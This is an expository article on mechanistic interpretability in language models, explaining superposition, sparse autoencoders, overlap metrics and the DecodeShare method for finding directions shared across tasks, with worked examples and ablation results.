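# Distributed and sparse features in language models: which directions are shared across prompts, and what that means for monosemanticity

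## What do "distributed", "sparse" and "monosemantic" mean?

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers for every word, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. They often treat each list as a sum of directions, where a direction represents some property of the text ("this is French") or of the computation. Some directions are used on nearly every text and others on only a few. The widely used ones are not necessarily less precise in meaning than the rarely used ones. It is easy to assume otherwise, partly because researchers use "distributed", "dense" and "sparse" for several largely unrelated properties.

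### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place:

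vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream holds 512 numbers per token.

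A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. How far an activation x points along a direction d is a single number, the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model's features, the properties it represents, each have a direction of this kind, so that

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each f is the strength of one feature on the current token. The classic illustration, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, repeat, comes from word vectors: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. Barez and colleagues list a good deal of evidence for the hypothesis and also a number of representations that do not fit it, and they treat it as a useful approximation.

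An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's original size. Its neurons are the entries just after the non-linear function. Because the function acts on one entry at a time, the axes of this inner space matter to the computation. The axes of the residual stream don't matter, since one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get the same model. For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves the word "neuron" for entries inside the MLP. Counting the neurons a direction uses is therefore meaningful inside an MLP, while the equivalent count in the residual stream depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

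### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

A neuron or direction is monosemantic if it has a single meaning and polysemantic if it has several unrelated ones. Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron were monosemantic. A few are, but polysemantic neurons are common. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's behaviour.

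The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. A model could therefore give each feature its own direction, overlapping slightly with others. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. The interference is small if most features are absent from most inputs.

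*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through nearly the smallest possible case, in which two features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. A decoder that reads a positive h as f₁ and a negative h as f₂ is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 that is one input in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout of h never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. Sharing one number this way therefore depends on the features being rare and on a non-linear step, which transformers have in every MLP.

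Small networks do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze five synthetic features into two dimensions and rebuild them. When all five features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, at angles other than 90 degrees. (The share of one dimension that a feature gets in this way is its capacity, the subject of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022).)

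If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition in several known ways, so finding them does not establish that a model uses superposition. Barez and colleagues state explicitly that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

The simplest explanation for a neuron that responds to several features is rotation. If two features each align with their own neuron and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Correlation is another possible explanation. If two properties of text tend to occur together, one neuron may represent a blend of them.

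Bricken and colleagues found a less obvious cause of polysemanticity in the way language models learn. In a simple example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of context, A to D, which never occur together and each have their own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the right token with certainty on A but must split its probability among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. The team also trained real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and some neurons were still polysemantic.

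Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real language model. In the essay on polysemanticity quoted above, the author judges that superposition accounts for a substantial fraction, but admits to having no demonstration of the other causes in real models.

### Sparse autoencoders and other tools

If features are rare and have directions, one can try to recover the directions from activations alone. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a large stock of a model's activations. It has two steps:

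f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, takes an activation x and computes its dot product with each row of the matrix W_enc. It adds an offset b_enc to each result, and the function σ, often a ReLU, sets negative values to zero. The output f is a list with one entry for every latent in the SAE's dictionary, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds the results to a fixed vector b_dec. The sum x̂ is the attempted reconstruction of x.

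Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original and the copy, under some constraint that keeps f sparse. The constraint is needed because dictionaries usually have more latents than the space has dimensions (Bricken and colleagues fitted between 512 and 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons), so many different combinations of latents can rebuild the same x. Requiring that only a few latents be active narrows the choice.

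Cunningham and colleagues add a penalty λ‖f‖₁, the sum of the latent values times a constant. Penalizing the number of active latents would match the aim more closely, but that count has no useful gradient for training. They also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all the values and lengthening all the directions. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f for each token, with k typically between 32 and 150.

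Many papers call the entries of an SAE's dictionary "features". Calling them "latents" and keeping "feature" for what the model itself represents is safer, because whether the two match has to be tested.

Four other tools come up repeatedly. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation to see what the model loses. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that responds to apostrophes, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to see whether the output changes as expected. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property of the text from activations. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining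 variation at right angles to it, and so on. It cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot list all the features of a layer in superposition.

### Neurons, prompts and meanings

"Distributed" is the most overloaded of the three terms. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to distinguish two of its senses. In the first, which he calls composition, one neuron stands for red, another for circle, and so on. A red circle activates two neurons, so the object is distributed over two features, but each feature has its own neuron. In the second, the most extreme form of superposition, each of the 16 patterns of four on-off neurons can stand for one coloured shape, and no neuron means anything by itself. Olah sets aside as trivial another sense, in which directions are merely rotated away from the neurons. That case is useful for studying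 which directions are shared across prompts, because it separates how many neurons a direction is spread over from how many prompts activate it and how many meanings it has.

As an example, we run a layer with four neurons on ten prompts and look at three directions. Direction P tracks position in the text and is active on all ten prompts. Direction F is active on only two prompts, both in French. Direction M is also active on only two prompts, an unrelated poem and set of rules for a dice game. At first, each direction lies along its own neuron, and the fourth neuron is idle. We then rotate the layer so that each direction has equal weight, up to sign, on all four neurons.

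| Direction | Weights on the four neurons | Weights after rotation | Prompts using it | Meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (position in text) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 10 of 10 | one |
| F (French) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 2 of 10 | one |
| M (poetry, dice) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ½, −½, ½, −½ | 2 of 10 | two |

P and F differ only in how many prompts use them, and F and M differ only in how many meanings they have. The rotation changes only how many neurons a direction is spread over, from one to four.

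The rotation also loses no information. Suppose a French prompt has strength 3 along P and 2 along F. The neuron activations are 3, 2, 0, 0 before the rotation and 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 after it. You can no longer tell from any single neuron whether the text is French, but the dot product with F is still 2 and the dot product with P is still 3. Every neuron has become polysemantic, while P and F are as monosemantic as before. There is no superposition here, because there are four neurons for four properties.

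*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a real counterpart of P in GPT-2 Small, a latent that is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger later in the text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a hypothetical case in which neurons have several meanings but each feature uses only one neuron. Each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The residual stream already carries information about the kind of text, which determines which meaning applies.

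These properties also differ in how easy they are to measure. A direction's weights show how widely it is spread over neurons. Measuring how often a direction is used requires counting, and the result depends on whether one counts tokens or prompts. For example, a direction for full stops is active on a small share of tokens but on almost every prompt that isn't very short.

Deciding whether a neuron has one meaning or several takes judgement. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which respond to things as unrelated as dice and poetry, from faceted ones, such as a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons and so arguably means cutlery, but says the distinction is currently subjective. The paper defines a monosemantic neuron as one that is active if and only if its feature is present. By that definition, the apostrophe latent of Cunningham and colleagues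 would not be monosemantic for apostrophes, because other latents cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". A looser and more practical definition requires only that a direction has one meaning in all the contexts where it is active, even if it misses some instances of that meaning.

### The word "dense"

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses "dense" for latents that activate frequently. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses it for a feature with weight on many neurons, say 10 to 20% of a layer, and *Toy Models of Superposition* uses it for a feature that is seldom zero. People also speak of dense weights and dense models. These uses describe different objects, so a model can be dense in one sense and sparse in another. An ordinary dense model can have very sparse SAE latents, and the definitions also allow a model with sparse weights to have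 dense latents.

The word is clear enough if it always comes with its noun:

- A dense latent is active on a large share of all tokens, by the usual convention more than 10%.
- A dense model is an ordinary transformer, in which nearly all weights are non-zero and all of them take part in processing every token.
- A weight-sparse model is a transformer trained so that almost all of its weights are zero.
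- A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts.

We describe a direction as "spread over" neurons because "dense" and "distributed" are ambiguous. We call a direction broadly shared if the model uses it on all or nearly all of the prompts or tasks tested, partly shared if on several, and specific if on only one or very few.

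## How is a direction sorted as broadly shared, partly shared or specific?

Sorting directions by how many prompts use them requires a rule for what counts as use. Most methods apply a score and a cut-off, because an activation nearly always has at least a tiny component along any given direction, so counting every nonzero component would make nearly every direction look broadly shared. Methods differ in which directions they start from and how they compute the score, and both choices can change the outcome substantially.

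### Score, threshold and count

The common recipe has four steps:

1. Choose candidate directions, such as the neurons of a layer, the latents of an SAE or the principal components of a set of activations.
2. Give each direction a usage score on every prompt or task.
3. Set a threshold τ, and treat a direction as in use wherever its score is at least τ.
4. Count the prompts or tasks on which each direction is in use.

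With n prompts, a direction with a count of n is broadly shared, one with a count of 1 is specific, and anything in between is partly shared. A count of 0 means no prompt in the test used the direction. With hundreds of prompts, it makes sense to loosen both cutoffs slightly so that a single odd prompt does not change a direction's category.

*Sharing Matters* (2024) uses perhaps the simplest complete sorting method. It scores each neuron by its activation, with a threshold of zero, and its prompts are translations of one English example into several languages. A neuron is all-shared if it is active in every language, partial-shared if it is active in more than one but not all, specific if it is active in exactly one, and non-activated if it is active in none. The paper sorts the neurons separately for each example, so the same neuron can be all-shared for one example and specific for another.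 *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) scores neurons by their importance for a language and has only two classes, language-shared and language-exclusive, with no class for neurons shared by only some of the languages.

The labels depend on the prompts tested. A direction for French is specific if one prompt in ten is French and broadly shared if all ten are.

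### Scores for single latents

An SAE makes scoring easier because its encoder sets most entries to exactly zero. The most common score is activation frequency, the share of tokens on which a latent is above zero. The 10% convention for dense latents is a threshold on this score. In an SAE with a plain ReLU, any positive value counts as active, however small. Many newer SAEs use a JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and outputs zero below it, so positive values under the threshold don't count as active.

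A prompt has many tokens and the recipe needs one score, which can be the highest value over all tokens, the average, or the value at the last token. A latent for full stops counts as in use on almost every prompt if one takes the highest value, but only on prompts that end in a full stop if one takes the last-token value. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tried averages and last-token values on Google's Gemma-3-27B. The two gave the same ranking of conditions, but only last-token values clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones. If one uses averages, they should be taken after the encoder, because an SAE learns to encode the activations of single tokens, and an average of fifty of them may resemble none of its training data.

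Activation frequency indicates how widely the model uses a latent but not on which texts. For that, one can compare a category of texts with everything else. The blog post *a black box made less opaque part 2*, a study of GPT-2 Small, uses a "specialist score":

specialist score = texts inside the category that activate the latent − texts outside it that do

A text counts only if the latent's activation reaches at least 5.0, a threshold the author chose more or less arbitrarily. The post's texts come in several wordings of the same content, such as "8-3" and "Eight minus three". When scoring latents on the symbolic version, the author leaves the verbal versions of the same topic out of the comparison, so that a latent for subtraction in general doesn't lose points for responding to subtraction in words. The top latents for simple arithmetic scored 33 for symbols, 31 for number words and 29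 for fuller prose. The same latent came top for both worded versions, but not for symbols.

The specialist score can be misleading because it is a raw difference between two counts. Suppose the category has 30 texts and there are 300 others. A latent active on all 30 and on 10 of the others scores 20, and so does a latent active on only 20 of the 30 and none of the others. A latent active on every text scores −270, far below the score of 0 for a latent that is never active. The score is therefore useful for finding specific latents but not for ranking the rest.

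Other scores correct for group size or for how much a latent's values vary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares three of them:

- The frequency ratio compares how often a latent is active in the two groups of text.
- Cohen's d is the difference between the latent's average values in the two groups, divided by their pooled standard deviation.
- ROC-AUC is the probability that a random example from the category has a higher value than a random example from outside it.

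On Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, the top 100 latents by each score were largely the same. But the paper traces the vast majority of them to particular tokens or short phrases, and it found no latent that tracks reasoning itself. Agreement between scores shows that the latents distinguish one set of texts from the other, though they may do so through something as superficial as the word "therefore".

### Overlap between sets of active latents

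Instead of scoring latents one at a time, one can compare prompts by the sets of latents they activate. If F(s) is the set of latents active on text s, the Jaccard overlap of two texts is

J(s, s′) = |F(s) ∩ F(s′)| / |F(s) ∪ F(s′)|

that is, the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. If one text activates latents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the other activates 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, they share one latent out of nine, and J is about 0.11. If neither text activates anything, J is undefined, an edge case for which *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes explicit provision.

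For two texts, Jaccard overlap is the fraction of the latents active in either text that are active in both. For three or more texts, researchers usually average the overlap over all pairs, and this average no longer determines how many latents fall into each category. For example, suppose three texts activate the sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. Every pair has an overlap of 1/3, latent a is broadly shared, and the other three are specific. If the sets are instead {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, a}, every pair still has an overlap of 1/3, but all three latents are partly shared.

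A Jaccard value also means little without a baseline. If each latent is active on a text with probability q, independently of the others, two texts will overlap by roughly q/(2 − q). That is 0.005 for q = 0.01 and 0.33 for q = 0.5, so an SAE that activates a larger share of its latents gives higher overlaps even if the texts have nothing in common.

The SAEs in Karne's study have 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 are active on a typical token. If latents were active independently, the overlap would be about 0.0005. The average overlap was 0.13 between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones, which serve as the baseline, and 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases. If each set holds 15 latents, unrelated sentences share three or four and sentences with the same meaning share eight or nine. The three or four can't be a coincidence and must come mostly from latents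 that are active at the end of a great many sentences, so the baseline is itself evidence of broadly shared latents.

The same formula can compare two latents by the sets of tokens on which they are active. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to find latents in one kind of SAE that have no counterpart in another, and calls a latent novel if its best match has an overlap below 0.1. As a check, the paper drew random token sets the same size as each latent's set. For rare latents, the overlaps of these random sets were routinely below 0.1 too, so rarity alone explains part of the apparent novelty. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) has no such check. It matched latents between two models, found best overlaps between 0.234 and 0.411, and drew its category boundaries inside that range, with the lowest category ending at 0.25. The paper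 says that these boundaries only describe the data at hand.

A high overlap also doesn't mean that people would find two inputs similar. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Jaccard overlap correlated with the similarity of the underlying activations, but its correlation with human judgements of category membership was close to zero.

Top-k overlap is a variant that compares only the k most active latents of each text or group of texts. This fixes the size of the sets, which removes one source of variation between models. It also gives more weight to broadly shared latents, since a latent that is strongly active on everything will be on every list. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a later post in the same series as the GPT-2 study, shows how far this can differ from an overlap of specialists:

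| Overlap between wordings of the same topic | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap of the latents with the highest specialist scores | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Share of the 20 most active latents in common | 18.9% | 60.3% |

The two models look almost the same when only specialist latents are compared, but the most active latents suggest that the larger model shares far more. Both can be true because specialist scores exclude broadly shared latents by design. However, a text activates about 1% of the dictionary in GPT-2 Small and between 7% and 38% in Gemma, so some of the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the models.

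### DecodeShare step by step

*DECODESHARE* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies the recipe without an SAE. Its candidates are principal components, and it counts tasks instead of prompts. Each task is a benchmark, such as a set of grade-school arithmetic problems or commonsense questions.

The name DecodeShare refers to the two phases in which a language model produces text. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results. During decoding, it generates one token at a time and reuses those results. DecodeShare looks only at activations from decoding, on the grounds that these directly determine the next token. For one layer of the model, it works as follows.

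The method runs the model on 128 calibration prompts from each task and records the layer's activation at each decoding step. It keeps the same number of activations for every task so that no task dominates.

**Centring** subtracts each task's average activation from all of that task's activations, leaving only the variation within the task.

The method pools the centred activations of all tasks and runs a single principal component analysis on them. It keeps the first k components, where k is the smallest number needed to account for 95% of the total variance. A separate analysis for each task would give each task its own axes, leaving no common directions to count.

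**Score.** For each task t and each direction i, compute the variance v of the task's activations along the direction. Then divide by the total over all the directions kept:

r(t, i) = v(t, i) / [v(t, 1) + v(t, 2) + … + v(t, k)]

This relative variance r is the usage score. It lies between 0 and 1, and the scores for each task add up to 1.

The shared set S(τ, m) contains every direction whose r is at least τ on at least m tasks. The default is τ = 0.001. In the strict version, m is the total number of tasks, so a direction has to reach the threshold on every task.

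At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the threshold of 0.001 is small but still about three times an even share. There, k is 2,989, so each direction would have a share of about 0.00033 if a task's variance were spread evenly. The threshold also limits the strict shared set to at most 1,000 directions, because the shares of a task add up to 1.

Shao and colleagues only separate shared directions from the others. But their count is enough to sort directions as broadly shared, partly shared or specific, using tasks instead of prompts.

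### A worked example

Suppose there are three tasks and four directions, with the relative variances in the table. Each task's shares add up to 1.

| Direction | Task A | Task B | Task C | Label at τ = 0.04 | Label at τ = 0.10 | Label at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | broadly shared | broadly shared | broadly shared |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | broadly shared | partly shared | partly shared |
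| 3 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 | specific | specific | not in use |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.24 | partly shared | partly shared | specific |

At τ = 0.10, direction 1 passes on all three tasks, so it is broadly shared. Direction 2 passes on A and C, and direction 4 passes on B and C, so both are partly shared. Direction 3 passes only on A, so it is specific. DecodeShare would return only direction 1 in its strict version (m = 3), and directions 1, 2 and 4 with m = 2.

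At τ = 0.25, direction 4 falls 0.01 short of the threshold on task C and becomes specific, while direction 3 no longer qualifies for any label. At τ = 0.04, direction 2 also meets the threshold on task B and becomes broadly shared. At τ = 0.01, all four directions are broadly shared, because no value in the table is smaller. Only direction 1 keeps its label throughout. Anyone who sorts directions this way should therefore report how many labels stay the same when the threshold changes.

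The scores also depend on each other. Direction 2 has a share of only 0.05 on task B, partly because direction 4 takes up 0.48. If the variance along direction 4 fell to zero on that task, direction 2's share would rise to almost 0.10 without any change in direction 2 itself.

### How large is the shared set?

Shao and colleagues tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters, first on eight tasks and then on a wider set of thirteen. The numbers below are for layer 10 and τ = 0.001.

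| Model | Width of the residual stream | Shared by all 8 tasks | Shared by all 13 tasks | Shared by at least 8 of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3,584 | 73 (2.0% of width) | 56 | 85 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4,096 | 109 (2.7%) | 0 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 112 (2.7%) | 110 | 143 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 4,544 | 124 (2.7%) | 122 | 154 |

Across eight tasks, between 2% and 3% of the directions in each model are broadly shared. The results are similar at layers 4, 20 and 24, where between 87 and 140 directions are broadly shared. These directions account for a disproportionate share of the variance. Each of the 109 in Llama-2 accounts for at least 0.1% of the variance on every task, so together they account for at least 10.9%.

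Which directions count as broadly shared depends on the tasks tested. With thirteen tasks, three models keep most of their shared directions, but Llama-2's set shrinks from 109 to none. The paper explains that under a strict rule, one unusual task can disqualify every direction. This is plausible, since 35 of Llama-2's directions still pass on at least eight tasks. In each of the four models, between 29 and 35 directions are partly shared, meaning they pass on eight to twelve of the thirteen tasks. The paper doesn't tabulate how many pass on only one task, so the three-way sort can't be completed from its numbers.

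The threshold τ matters even more, as in the worked example. In an eight-task analysis with 2,989 components, the shared set has 2,353 members at τ = 0.0001, 109 at τ = 0.001 and one at τ = 0.01. The share of variance kept in the pooling step matters less. Raising it from 80% to 99% reduces the shared set from 144 members to 89.

Shao and colleagues ran two tests to check whether tasks could agree on this many directions by chance. Both tests preserve each task's data but break the correspondence between tasks. The permutation test shuffles values within each task 2,000 times. The scramble test applies random rotations and recomputes the principal components 200 times. In both tests the number of shared directions stayed near zero, and the p-values (at most 0.0005 and 0.005) are the lowest possible with this many repetitions. With a looser threshold of 0.0003, which is below an even share,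 Llama-3.1 and Falcon failed the scramble test because their larger shared sets of 670 and 530 directions were no bigger than scrambled data would produce.

These tests rule out coincidence, but tasks may still share directions for reasons that have little to do with what solving them requires. The activations of language models vary much more along some directions than along others. If the directions with the most variation are the same for any kind of text, all tasks will share them.

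Results for other model sizes are mixed. The shared sets of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B have between 87 and 132 members, while those of the three layers tested in Llama-2-70B have 21, 2 and 13. The paper draws no conclusion about the effect of scale, which would be hard to determine from so few models.

### What happens when the shared directions are removed?

A direction can vary a lot without affecting the model's output. Shao and colleagues therefore removed the whole shared set and measured how accuracy changed. If Q is the matrix whose columns are the shared directions, they replaced each activation h during decoding with

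h − αQQᵀh

where α is the strength of the removal. At α = 1, the activation loses its entire component in the shared subspace, which is the set of all combinations of shared directions. To measure accuracy, they compared the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, so that badly formatted output could not count as a wrong answer.

Since shared directions have high variance by construction, removing them takes out more of the activation than removing an equal number of others would. The team measured this as energy, the average squared length of the part removed, and designed two controls with the same energy. One uses as many directions as the shared set, none of them shared, and increases α to compensate. The other keeps α at 1 and adds more unshared directions until the energy matches, which took 1,843 of them. These are the results for layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, in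 per cent correct:

| Task | Unmodified model | Shared set removed | Same number of other directions | 1,843 other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7 | 21.7 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 47.4 | 27.0 | 41.0 | 46.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 51.2 | 27.2 | 45.4 | 48.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 55.5 | 54.9 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 17.7 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 16.5 |

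On the first three tasks, removing the shared set leaves the model at about the level of guessing, while removing far more unshared directions has very little effect. This is strong evidence that the model depends on something in the shared subspace. StrategyQA and AQuA are uninformative because the unmodified model is already close to guessing on them. The control with 1,843 directions is the cleaner of the two, because matching the energy with fewer directions requires an α above 1, which subtracts more than the whole component and reverses its sign.

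Because the tested task had helped to choose the directions, Shao and colleagues also estimated the shared set from all tasks but one and tested it on the task left out. Average accuracy over eight tasks fell from 40.1% to 33.9%, against 40.3% for a control. The effect remained but was much smaller. CommonsenseQA, for instance, lost about 4 points instead of 30. The two experiments have slightly different baselines, so other settings may also have differed, but part of the larger effect is probably particular to the tasks used for estimation.

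Removal did more damage when the model had to write out its answers, with average accuracy falling from 27.4% to 15.1%. Some of this drop occurred because fewer outputs contained a recognisable answer (51.5%, down from 70.5%).

The team then put the removed component back at every step. This corrected every multiple-choice answer that the removal had made wrong, but that result was guaranteed because restoring the component at every step recreates the original activation. A more informative experiment used the component from a different question that the model had answered correctly. Among 169 AQuA questions that Llama-2 got wrong because of the layer-10 removal, restoring the question's own component corrected 127, and inserting one from another question corrected 133.

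A component borrowed from another question can't contain the answer to the current one. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shared subspace is a general channel for making decisions. A simpler possible explanation is that later layers rely on the component's average value, which the formula removes along with the rest of the component. Replacing the component with its average instead of zero would help distinguish these explanations. Deeper in the network, the component seems to carry more specific information. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, a question's own component rescued all 122 spoiled answers, while a borrowed one rescued only 30.

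To study what the subspace represents, the team split a 32-dimensional version of it into the 3 directions that feed most directly into the output and the 29 others. Removing the 3 had no harmful effect, but removing the 29 caused a 16.8-point drop. Probes trained on those 29 directions detected digits very well, and detected equation symbols and words that mark steps of reasoning moderately well. The shared subspace thus contains several kinds of information, though these results don't show what any single direction in it means.

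### Are the shared directions particular to decoding?

Shao and colleagues' other main claim is that the shared set must be estimated from decoding. They estimated a second set from the last token of each prompt during prefill. The two sets point in very different directions, with an average angle of 80 degrees between them. In one experiment with 48 directions from each set, removing the decoding directions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, while removing the prefill directions changed it by only 0.2 points.

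Other results in the same paper do not fit this claim. With 16 directions from each phase, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 55.6% to 36.4% for the decoding set and to 36.0% for the prefill set, while random directions had almost no effect. The pattern was the same on ARC-Challenge, and on both tasks with 126 directions per set. The decoding set did far more harm than the prefill set mainly when the model had to write out a solution, as on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, where 16 decoding directions reduced accuracy from 19.6% to 3.6% and 16 prefill directions reduced it only to 19.1%. The evidence for the claim is therefore stronger for written solutions than for multiple-choice decisions.

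The way the model picks its tokens also affects the result. By default, the model always takes the most probable token. When Llama-2 sampled at random instead, every layer tested still had a small shared set, but that set had rotated by an average of 57 to 71 degrees. The finding that some directions are shared is therefore more robust than any particular list of them.

### What the method misses

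Centring hides any direction along which the activations have a constant component. Suppose that component is exactly 5 on every token of every task. Subtracting each task's average leaves 0 everywhere, so the direction has zero variance and counts as unused, even though all the tasks share it. An SAE latent for the same direction could be active on 100% of tokens.

Centring also removes any direction whose value is constant within each task but differs between tasks, even though this would be an ideal example of a specific direction. Such a direction might have a value of 5 on every arithmetic token and 0 everywhere else. DecodeShare therefore measures only which directions vary within tasks, not all the directions the model uses.

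Principal components cause a different problem, because they are always at right angles to each other and a model's features need not be. Take two features with directions 60 degrees apart. Only task A uses the first and only task B uses the second, with equal variance. Both features are specific. But the first principal component of the pooled data lies halfway between them, at 30 degrees to each, and the second is at right angles to the first. The share of a task's variance along a component is the squared cosine of the angle between the component and the task's feature:

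| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | cos² 30° = 0.75 | cos² 30° = 0.75 |
| Second principal component | cos² 60° = 0.25 | cos² 60° = 0.25 |

At any threshold up to 0.25, both components pass on both tasks. The sort therefore yields two broadly shared directions, each a mix of two features that are actually specific. The removal experiments can't detect this error because they remove the whole shared subspace, and removing this plane would harm both tasks whichever axes are used to describe it. Using SAE latents as candidates would avoid the problem because their directions can overlap, but the sort would then depend on the SAE's size and random training seed.

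## How much do related prompts share inside the model?

Two prompts can be alike in more than one way. They may set the same task in different words, mark the same point of grammar in different languages, ask different questions of one kind, or have nothing in common except that both assign the model a role. DecodeShare does not separate these cases, because its tasks differ in subject, format and wording all at once. Four other studies each keep one thing constant across prompts and vary another:

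| What the prompts have in common | What varies | Where the study looks for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Instruction or worked examples | Attention heads |
| A grammatical concept | Language | SAE latents |
| The task | The question | Directions built from the model's written reasoning |
| An instruction to play a role | The occupation | Average change in the activations |

The four studies use different units, so ranking them by their percentages would be meaningless. But all four also include interventions on the model, which give some indication of what the shared part does.

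### The same task as an instruction or as examples

An instruction prompt describes a task, as in "Given a country, output its capital city". An example prompt lists solved cases followed by an unsolved one, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Both specify the same task, yet a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving the opposites of a fixed set of words varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt's style and wording. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of the model that both styles use.

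The researchers compared attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention module and each add a vector to the residual stream. To interpret a head's vector, they used the logit lens, which treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation and lists the tokens it would make most likely. On prompts about capitals, some heads yield "cities" and "towns" instead of the name of any city. The paper calls these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a prepared list of words for the task, and it qualifies for a prompt style if it does so on at least 10% of the prompts.

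For each of 17 simple tasks, the team collected one set of heads from instruction prompts and another from example prompts, using only prompts the model answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's heads appeared in both sets. Similar tasks, such as looking up different kinds of facts, shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

However, the same head can write different vectors for different tasks, so two tasks can share a head without sharing a direction. For example, head 25 in layer 16 yields words for cities on both styles of capital-city prompt, but words for companies when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. Counting shared heads alone would therefore overstate how similar these two tasks are.

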